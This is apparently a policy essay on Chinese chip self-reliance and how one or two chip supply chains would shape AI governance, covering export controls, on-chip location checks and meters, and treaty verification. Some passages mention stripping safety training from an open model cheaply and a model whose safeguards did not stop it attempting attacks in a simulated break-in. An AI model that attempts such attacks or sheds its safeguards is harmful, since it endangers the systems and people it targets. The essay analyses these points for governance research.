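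The figures below are in billions of yuan and come from the IPO prospectus of YMTC's parent company, as reported in *YMTC parent seeks 33 billion yuan in Shanghai IPO after profit surge* (Nordqvist, 2026).

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 18.7 | 45.2 | 63.2 | 47.0 |
| Net profit | −19.2 | 6.8 | 14.2 | 33.4 |

Prices exaggerate both the loss and the recovery, because the whole NAND market slumped in 2023 and was short of supply in 2026. Shipments are a better measure. *中 YMTC, 낸드 물량서 'SK하이닉스' 앞지르나…'청주 19조'로 맞선다* (Kwon, 2026) reports that YMTC's shipments grew by about 50 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which raised its world share from 12 to 16 per cent and put it third, behind Samsung and SK Hynix. It ranked fifth by revenue because it sells fewer of the expensive drives that AI data centres use.

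YMTC did worse on layer count than on output, slipping from level with the leaders to about a generation behind. It had to scale back its layer count because of yield problems with Chinese tools, according to a TechInsights analysis in Notebookcheck's *YMTC builds homegrown NAND production line to sidestep U.S. sanctions*. China Daily's *Memory chipmaker passes IPO coaching review* (2026) reported that in August 2026 YMTC was mass-producing 267-layer chips and developing chips with more than 300 layers. SK Hynix expects more than half of its Korean capacity to be making 321-layer chips by the end of 2026.

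NAND suits a company in YMTC's position because it does not need EUV lithography. The hardest step is etching deep, narrow holes through all the layers, and manufacturers can make this easier by building several shorter stacks and joining them. YMTC also makes the memory cells and their control circuits on separate wafers and bonds them, which helps it add layers with its existing tools, according to Kwon (2026), in *中 YMTC, IPO로 삼성·SK 추격 가속…낸드 출하량 세계 3위*. Like SMIC's repeated exposures, the extra stacking and bonding steps let the company do without a better machine but slow production.

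Most of YMTC's output still depends on foreign equipment. Its first two factories, which can process 200,000 wafers a month, ran largely on Western machines before the listing. In 2024, Chinese toolmakers such as AMEC, Naura and Piotech were replacing foreign suppliers for major steps, but YMTC still needed equipment from ASML and Lam Research, according to TechNode's *YMTC advances homegrown chipmaking technology* (2024).

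YMTC's new factories are a better test of Chinese tools. Tom's Hardware puts the Chinese share of the company's equipment at about 45 per cent overall and above 50 per cent in its third factory, which should process 50,000 wafers a month by 2027. YMTC is aiming for up to 70 per cent in its fourth factory (Wang, 2026, *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab*). However, *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026) reports that advanced NAND still depends on foreign suppliers.

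Besides the listing, an unpublished Chinese rule has contributed to the change. Officials usually reject a new chip factory unless at least half of its equipment is Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *YMTC's third Wuhan fab clears Beijing's 50 percent domestic tooling threshold*. The controls also hinder YMTC's competitors, since Samsung and SK Hynix need American licences to upgrade their factories in China. YMTC now has 38.5 per cent of the Chinese NAND market, more than Samsung, according to Radar Digital's *Samsung and SK Hynix upgrade factories in China as YMTC advances* (2026).

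### What a country can replace quickly

Korea replaced its supply of hydrogen fluoride in about six months, but needed three and a half years to begin mass-producing a photoresist. YMTC took about four years to equip a factory with mostly Chinese tools. Hydrogen fluoride was the easiest because the requirement was fixed. A chipmaker could state the purity it needed, test a sample and use the new acid in the same machines. A new etching machine has to work with everything before and after it on the production line, and the standard it has to meet rises every few years.

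Small weaknesses also add up over a production line, so domestic tools that are each nearly as good as the foreign ones can make a much worse factory. Suppose a chip passes through 500 steps and each step ruins one chip in 1,000. About 61 per cent of the chips survive. If each step instead ruins two in 1,000, only about 37 per cent survive.

A chip factory needs every part of its supply chain, so China can't do without foreign suppliers until it has replaced the part that takes longest. If 70 per cent of a factory's tools are Chinese and foreign firms stop servicing the rest, production still stops. China's domestic content figures measure how many suppliers it has replaced, but they are a poor guide to how long its factories could run without the others.

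A shortage of photoresist could halt a production line, just as a shortage of machines could. TrendForce reported that China made only about 10 per cent of the photoresist it used in 2024 and aimed for 40 per cent by 2026. High-end photoresist lasts three to six months, so a factory cannot stockpile it as Huawei stockpiled memory. When Japan's Shin-Etsu briefly paused supplies in 2021, SMIC's efficiency reportedly fell by about 20 per cent.

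EUV lithography is the extreme case, because an EUV machine depends on a long chain of lasers, mirrors, coatings and control systems. ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers began volume production with EUV only around 2019, even though ASML could buy parts anywhere. Nikon and Canon also had open access to suppliers and customers, but neither ever sold a production EUV machine. If China needed the same 13 years from its 2025 prototype, it would reach volume production in 2038. It may need less time, because its engineers know that the design works and have parts of ASML's machines to study.

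Judging by these cases, China is more likely to make progress in memory than in the most advanced processors. CXMT, the DRAM company trying to make high-bandwidth memory, can follow YMTC's route by buying Chinese etching and deposition tools, accepting lower yields at first and selling everything it makes. That fits the forecasts that China's memory shortage will ease well before its lithography problem.

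### How far China's market changes the comparison

China buys about 30% of the world's chips. Japanese and Korean memory makers had to win American customers to reach an efficient scale, but YMTC could become the world's third-largest NAND supplier by shipments while selling mostly within China. Chinese toolmakers have dozens of factories to sell to, whereas a Korean chemical company had two large chipmakers to sell to. China can also support several competing suppliers of the same tool, which the Soviet Union never allowed.

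The size of China's market helps less with EUV machines. ASML spread its research costs over the 44 it sold worldwide in 2024. A Chinese producer might sell only a handful a year to SMIC and Huawei, so the state would have to pay for nearly all the development.

Exporters also lose more revenue when a cut-off closes a large market to them. Morita lost its main foreign market over a product that Korea could replace in six months. Foreign toolmakers risk losing the much larger Chinese market, though slowly, because Chinese factories still need many of their machines.

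Chinese chip buyers are more demanding than Soviet ministries were, because Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei compete with one another and lose business if their equipment is bad. Purchase quotas weaken that pressure, because a toolmaker whose customers must buy half of their equipment in China can sell machines they would otherwise refuse. Beijing seems aware of the danger, since officials can waive the 50 per cent rule for advanced production lines, where poor tools would do the most damage.

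## What each outcome means for governing AI

Governments can find, count and withhold chips, which makes chips useful both for limiting dangerous AI and for holding back a rival. Export controls therefore also affect how well anyone could regulate AI. If one supply chain keeps serving most of the world, its home government can set terms for nearly everyone. If China builds a separate chain, any worldwide limit on AI would need Beijing's agreement and a way for each side to check that the other is complying.

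### Why regulators care about chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) first set out this idea in full in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They list four useful properties of computing power. It is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a building that uses a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because sellers can withhold physical chips, while anyone can copy a public algorithm. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and look up their speeds. Its supply is concentrated, because only a handful of firms make the chips and the machines used to produce them. Sastry and colleagues rated computing power high on all four properties, and data, algorithms and skilled people high on none.

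Regulators could also leave ordinary computing alone. The same team estimates that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of the advanced chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

Some rules already use computing power as a trigger. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which is about what Meituan's LongCat 2.0 needed. A US executive order from October 2023 required developers to report training runs above a higher threshold, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Both rules relied on developers' self-reported figures, as Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

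Better chips and algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less hardware every year. Sastry and colleagues therefore expect AI systems with risky abilities to eventually run on computers that no regulator can track. They want governments to use the large clusters they can still control to develop defences before then.

### One dominant supply chain

The United States can already decide who buys the best chips, and its licence requirements depend on the buyer's ownership as well as its location. A rule from November 2023 requires a licence to send advanced chips anywhere outside the United States if the buyer is a company headquartered in China or a subsidiary of one. According to Quartz, BIS restated the rule in 2026 amid questions about whether Chinese firms' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia had bought chips without licences. The United States can also restrict individual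 companies. On 23 November 2026 it put Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore on a control list, according to the South Korean news site iNews24.

It can also make sellers check their customers. Nvidia has cut its list of approved buyers in Asia by more than half after visiting data centres, verifying contracts and interviewing users, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Tom's Hardware. Checks on cloud customers have a known weakness because a customer refused by one provider can split its work among several others.

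Location checks built into the chips would go further. Reuters (2025) reported in December that Nvidia had built such a feature. According to Chinascope, it estimates a chip's location from how long the chip takes to exchange messages with Nvidia's servers. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen needs at least 26 milliseconds to receive a message from a server in Singapore and reply. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is not in Shenzhen. A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem closer.

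The method also needs proof that the right chip replied, since otherwise a computer in Singapore could answer for a chip in Shenzhen. Nvidia's chips provide this through attestation, in which a chip uses a secret key to prove its identity. The Ukrainian news site dev.ua reported that the location feature would come first to the Blackwell generation, which has better security for attestation than earlier chips such as the H200.

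The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of location check. As drafted, it would accept facility inspections, attestations by companies or signals from the chips. In mid-November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering for the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that they could do the tracking. Nvidia did not confirm this.

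Nvidia then adopted part of the idea. On 30 November, the day before Jensen Huang faced questions in the House of Representatives, the company said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies the identity and location of chips for BIS audits. It also promised to keep inspecting customers' sites, apply the new remote-access rules worldwide and hire a chief compliance officer who reports to both Huang and the board. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, describes this as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

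Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 chips at the time, or about a week of Nvidia's production. Smugglers will not install it, but their chips would stand out by failing to report. If Nvidia ships 5,000 chips to a company in Malaysia and only 4,000 report from there, inspectors know to check that company. The tool cannot catch a Chinese lab that rents chips in Malaysia, because those chips are where they should be, so the remote-access rule is based on who the customer is rather than where the chips are.

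Some officials and commentators want chips that Washington could switch off remotely. Nvidia rejects this because hackers could use the same switch. In August 2025 it said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025).

These powers have two serious limits as a way of governing AI. First, they apply to foreign buyers, but the companies with the most computing power are American and need no export licence to train a model at home. Restraining those companies would take domestic law, and the main federal reporting rule is no longer in force. Second, a single dominant supply chain concentrates power in one government, whose decisions bind people who cannot vote it out. Sastry and colleagues list this concentration among the main risks of governing AI through chips.

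### What happens when a government uses its chokepoint

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described the wider pattern in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). A state that controls the hub of a global network can watch what passes through it or cut others off from it. The more openly it does either, the more reason others have to build a route around the hub. This matters particularly for AI because both powers depend on the same hub. If US export controls push Chinese labs onto Chinese chips, Washington loses its ability to cut them off and much of its knowledge of what they are doing.

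In July 2025 Washington agreed to let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China, two months after a bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, had proposed location checks. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained back doors that would let outsiders track it or shut it down. Nvidia denied that it did, and nobody has shown publicly that such a back door exists. Beijing then discouraged buyers from purchasing the chip. The bill was enough to give Beijing a security argument against American hardware, even though the H20 did not have the proposed location checks.

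The episode is weaker evidence that the proposal caused the refusal. Beijing already wanted self-reliance, and it later kept out most H200s too. The regulator's suspicion may therefore have been a convenient reason for a decision Beijing would have made anyway.

Countries without Beijing's ambitions would provide better evidence. The order that led Anthropic to switch off its two best models in June 2026 has already alarmed some of them. Woodward and Rogoyski say that users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy. They advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own territory, keep open-weight models in reserve and pool resources with their neighbours. A country could do all of that on Nvidia's chips, so the lesson allies have learned so far is more about American models than American hardware. If Malaysian or Emirati data-centre owners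 began choosing Huawei's chips to avoid Fleet Intelligence, the objection would look much stronger.

### Verifying a limit across two supply chains

Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither would train a model above a certain size until it had passed safety tests. Each would want to know that the other was not training one in secret. Inspectors would have to find out how many chips exist, where they are and what they are being used for.

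| What inspectors check | Needed from the American side | Needed from the Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made | Records from Nvidia, other designers, TSMC and the makers of HBM | Records from Huawei, other designers, SMIC and Chinese memory makers |
| Where the chips are | A list of large data centres at home and abroad | The same, plus an account of rented and smuggled foreign chips |
| What the chips do | Access to operators' records and large sites | The same |

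With one supply chain, an American official can start from Nvidia's sales records, which show how many chips exist and who first bought them, though estimates of smuggling show that the records are imperfect. Nvidia has no records of Huawei's Ascend chips, so outsiders have to infer Huawei's output from wafers, memory and investment notes, and they can be badly wrong. McGuire's median estimate for 2025, for example, was too low by about 400,000 chips, half of what Huawei probably made.

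An error that large would make an agreement worthless because, by Cunningham's estimate, 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could pre-train a model the size of Kimi K3 in about seven weeks. The missing chips were mostly older 910Cs, but the same number of 950DTs would fill eight clusters of that size.

Chinese inspectors would have a harder task, because American chips are much better. At the same speeds, about 5,000 of Nvidia's GB300s could do the job in 50 days. That is less than a thousandth of the chips Nvidia will make in 2026, whereas 50,000 Ascends are about a thirtieth of Huawei's output. To rule out one hidden cluster, China would have to account for American chips roughly 40 times as precisely as the United States would have to account for Huawei's. The gap in output that gives Washington its advantage would therefore also make an American promise harder to check.

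Inspectors could improve the counts by comparing records. Each Ascend 950 contains two processor dies and a set amount of memory, so the number of good dies from SMIC, the memory supplied and the number of finished chips should be consistent. A factory that hid 50,000 chips would have to falsify several sets of records. On the American side, many of the records belong to companies in Taiwan and South Korea, whose governments would have to cooperate. Taiwan's role would be especially awkward, because Beijing claims the island as its own territory. Neither side could fully reconstruct what its factories made before the agreement.

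Counting the chips would not show where they are. Large clusters give off heat that infrared satellites can detect, and they need big power connections. But 5,000 GB300s with their supporting equipment would draw only about 10 megawatts, less than many ordinary data centres. Ansari notes that electricity use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other work such as climate simulation, and that no published study has measured how often monitoring it would raise false alarms.

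Inspectors could examine billing records, network traffic and power use to learn what the chips are doing. In one set of tests, software used such signals to identify AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. Even at that accuracy, most of the jobs it flags could be false alarms if training runs are rare. Suppose a country runs 1,000 large computing jobs and 20 of them are training runs. If the software is 95 per cent accurate on both training runs and other jobs, it will correctly flag 19 training runs and wrongly flag 49 other jobs. The tests also took place in data centres where nobody was trying to hide anything.

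A meter on each chip would give firmer answers. Ansari compares three designs. Engineers could adapt the counters that Nvidia's H100 already uses to track its operations, which would be cheap but easy to tamper with. They could scatter about 10,000 tiny security blocks across a chip, each of which would let the chip run only while its licence lasts. These would add up to 400 million transistors, or half a per cent of those on an H100. Or they could put a separate processor in a sealed case to monitor everything that enters and leaves the AI chip.

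Each design raises a problem of trust when the two sides make their own chips. After its complaints about the H20, China would have little reason to trust a meter that Nvidia had built under American law, and the United States would have little reason to trust Huawei's. Both could build the meter to an open design that engineers on either side can examine. Inspectors could then pick chips at random and take them apart to check that the factory had followed the design. Ansari argues that the standard should be a meter that shows evidence of tampering, rather than one nobody can break. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies this standard when it inspects nuclear sites.

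Both sides would also want to protect their secrets, since a full record of a training run could reveal how a company builds its models. Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem and developed devices that give inspectors just enough information about a warhead to confirm compliance. Sastry and colleagues suggest that a chip could similarly report only whether a computation followed the rules.

None of this hardware is ready. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If work began in January 2027, inspectors could start relying on the meters between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. The United States could impose meters on buyers only while they depend on its chips, and China's dependence may have fallen a long way by then. An agreement before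 2030 would have to use declarations, site visits and power records. Inspectors could start using these now, but a determined government could evade them more easily than meters.

### Would two independent powers bargain better?

Some people may see an advantage in China's independence in chips. A government that depends on its rival's chips has little reason to sign an agreement, because the rival can change the terms at any time. The rival also has little reason to accept limits on itself when it can restrict the other side without giving anything up. If both countries can build powerful models on their own chips, each has something to give up and a reason to send inspectors.

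The nuclear record partly supports this. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviets had come close to American numbers. They checked compliance with satellites, because neither controlled the other's factories. But countries of very unequal power have also made agreements that inspectors could verify. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, five states kept nuclear weapons while most others agreed not to acquire them, and the IAEA still inspects the facilities of the states without weapons.

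Nuclear export controls also show that a control system can survive without a single chokepoint. Sastry and colleagues report that each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The system has worked tolerably well because the supplier governments mostly share an interest in it. Two AI chip supply chains, each with one leading foundry, would be much more concentrated. Washington and Beijing could each police their own chain and agree on common rules for sales to everyone else.

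The United States and China could also undercut each other's conditions on chip sales. If Washington refused chips to a country that would not accept safety inspections, Huawei could offer its Ascend chips without conditions, and Washington might then drop its own to keep the customer. The bargaining argument is therefore strongest for a treaty between two governments that already want limits. China's independence in chips would not make either government want them, and it would reduce the pressure Washington could put on a reluctant Beijing.

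### Open models run on either chain

Chip controls do little to restrict a model that anyone can download. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes if stored as 4-bit numbers, the format DeepSeek uses for much of V4. That fits in the memory of five Nvidia B300s or 15 Ascend 950DTs with 96 gigabytes each, plus some working space. BIS's remote-access rule starts at about 760 H200s, and no plausible inspection system would look for clusters of 5 or 15 chips.

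Kimi K3 is already capable enough for this to matter. In the British and American tests, it completed the whole simulated break-in once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Users can also remove safeguards from a published model. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for $200, using a single chip.

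Open models keep improving after release as other developers adapt them. Jin and colleagues found that in every size class, the best adaptations repeatedly matched or beat the official models on standard tests. The improvement was largest for small models, which need the fewest chips. They also found that Chinese policy documents link openness to technological self-reliance, because anyone can run and modify an open model without a foreign company's permission. President Xi Jinping called for more open-source AI at a conference in Shanghai in 2026.

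A limit on training would also need rules about publishing, whether the world has one supply chain or two, because a single release could put a model beyond the reach of both governments. Open models help inspectors in one way, since outsiders can estimate the computing power used to train a published model, as Cunningham did for LongCat. This method only works if developers report their training data honestly, and it cannot detect unpublished models.

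### A partly dependent China

China in late 2026 is between the two outcomes. Huawei makes usable chips, but rented and smuggled foreign chips are expected to provide nearly half of Chinese firms' computing power at the end of the year. In principle, this dependence gives Washington its greatest leverage, because Chinese labs would quickly feel the loss of those chips.

Washington could use that leverage by cutting the labs off, or it could threaten to do so unless Beijing agrees to measures such as safety tests or a limit on publishing dangerous models. The threat works only if Beijing believes that agreeing would preserve its access, and Washington has changed course several times since April 2025. Beijing has been just as changeable about what its companies may import, and permission to buy chips is a weak incentive if Beijing may not let its companies use it. In February 2026, two months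 after President Trump approved H200 sales, Nvidia had not sold one in China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

Renting out chips also provides information that selling them directly does not. The White House was able to say publicly that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on GB300s in Thailand, but nobody outside Meituan and its supplier seems to know for certain who made the chips behind LongCat. When a Chinese lab rents, its computing power is in a third country, an outside company runs it, and American suppliers know what they shipped there. If the lab moves its computing to China, all three sources of information disappear.

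The Institute for Security and Technology describes remote-access limits as a shift from blocking individual shipments to managing how Chinese firms accumulate and use computing power over time. Under the November rule, BIS could approve a rented cluster on the condition that the operator reports very large training runs. Some Chinese labs might accept this, since the alternative is a long wait for Ascend chips. Beijing might forbid it for the same reasons it questioned the H20.

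Congress is moving the other way. At the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said the door on chips going to China "must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He named remote access from Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand as part of the problem. Closing that door would reduce Chinese computing power for a few years, but it would also move the training runs that most concern safety regulators to places where Americans can observe them least.

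### If the important decisions come soon

Most of the benefit of export controls comes before most of the harm. Huawei's output will probably stay far below Nvidia's until at least 2028, while any separate Chinese ecosystem that the controls encourage would matter more in the 2030s. The case for the controls therefore depends partly on when people will make the most important decisions about AI, such as whether to let AI systems run military operations or direct their own development.

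Suppose the controls improve the outcome by 10 points if decisions about governing AI come before 2031, because the United States is far ahead and can set terms. Suppose they worsen it by 6 points if the decisions come later, because China then has its own chip supply chain and less reason to cooperate. If p is the chance that the decisions come before 2031, the controls are worthwhile when 10p is greater than 6(1 − p), or when p is above 37.5 per cent. These numbers are invented to illustrate what people disagree about.

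| Assumption | Early gain | Late loss | Controls worthwhile if the chance of an early date is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 6 | 37.5% |
| China would have built its own chain anyway | 10 | 2 | 17% |
| The United States wastes its lead | 3 | 6 | 67% |

People who expect very capable AI within a few years will tend to favour the controls, while people who expect it in the 2040s will worry more about losing China's dependence on US technology. But two people with the same timetable can disagree about how much the controls speed up Chinese independence. The earlier evidence suggests that Beijing wanted its own chips anyway and that the controls made it want them more, so the long-term loss is probably smaller than the most pessimistic critics suppose. How much people value the short-term gain depends on what they expect the United States to do with its lead.

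A lead could give American companies more time and computing power for safety work. If they are 6.5 months ahead, the government could require three months of testing before each major release and still leave them ahead. Companies with ten times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals could give half of it to safety research and keep a fivefold advantage. They could also use their best models to find and repair software flaws weaker models will later be able to attack, which is the kind of defence Sastry and colleagues recommend.

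No American company can easily turn a national lead into time for safety on its own, because its closest rivals are also American. If Anthropic delayed a model for three months, OpenAI or Google could overtake it, however far behind China's Moonshot was. Using the lead this way would probably take a law that binds all of them. The lead makes such a law less risky but does not make it more likely to pass.

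Abiri argues that talk of a lead makes regulation less likely. In what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", governments give up safety rules because they believe speed will make them secure. When Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the race to China. Abiri thinks giving up the rules is a bad trade because leads last only months and the lack of rules could do lasting harm. As each country speeds up, it also gives the other a reason to drop its own safeguards.

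The moratorium illustrates the argument but also its limits, because it did not become law. Abiri's evidence that leads are short comes from comparing models, whereas the lead in chips has lasted for years. If AI systems come to do much of the work of developing better AI, the number of copies a country can run will matter as well as the quality of its best model, and the chip lead would count for more than the model gap suggests. The lead would then be more useful for safety, but also more tempting to exploit at full speed.

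Export controls do not settle which of these happens. At the December hearing Scott said there would be "a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" and that losing was not an option. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted chips kept from the Chinese military just as firmly, but also called for an end to "unlimited development of artificial intelligence" at home. Both would restrict the same chips, so Chinese leaders have little reason to assume that Washington would use a lead to proceed more cautiously. They could reasonably respond by pushing their own labs harder, unless the United States accepted limits that Chinese inspectors could check.
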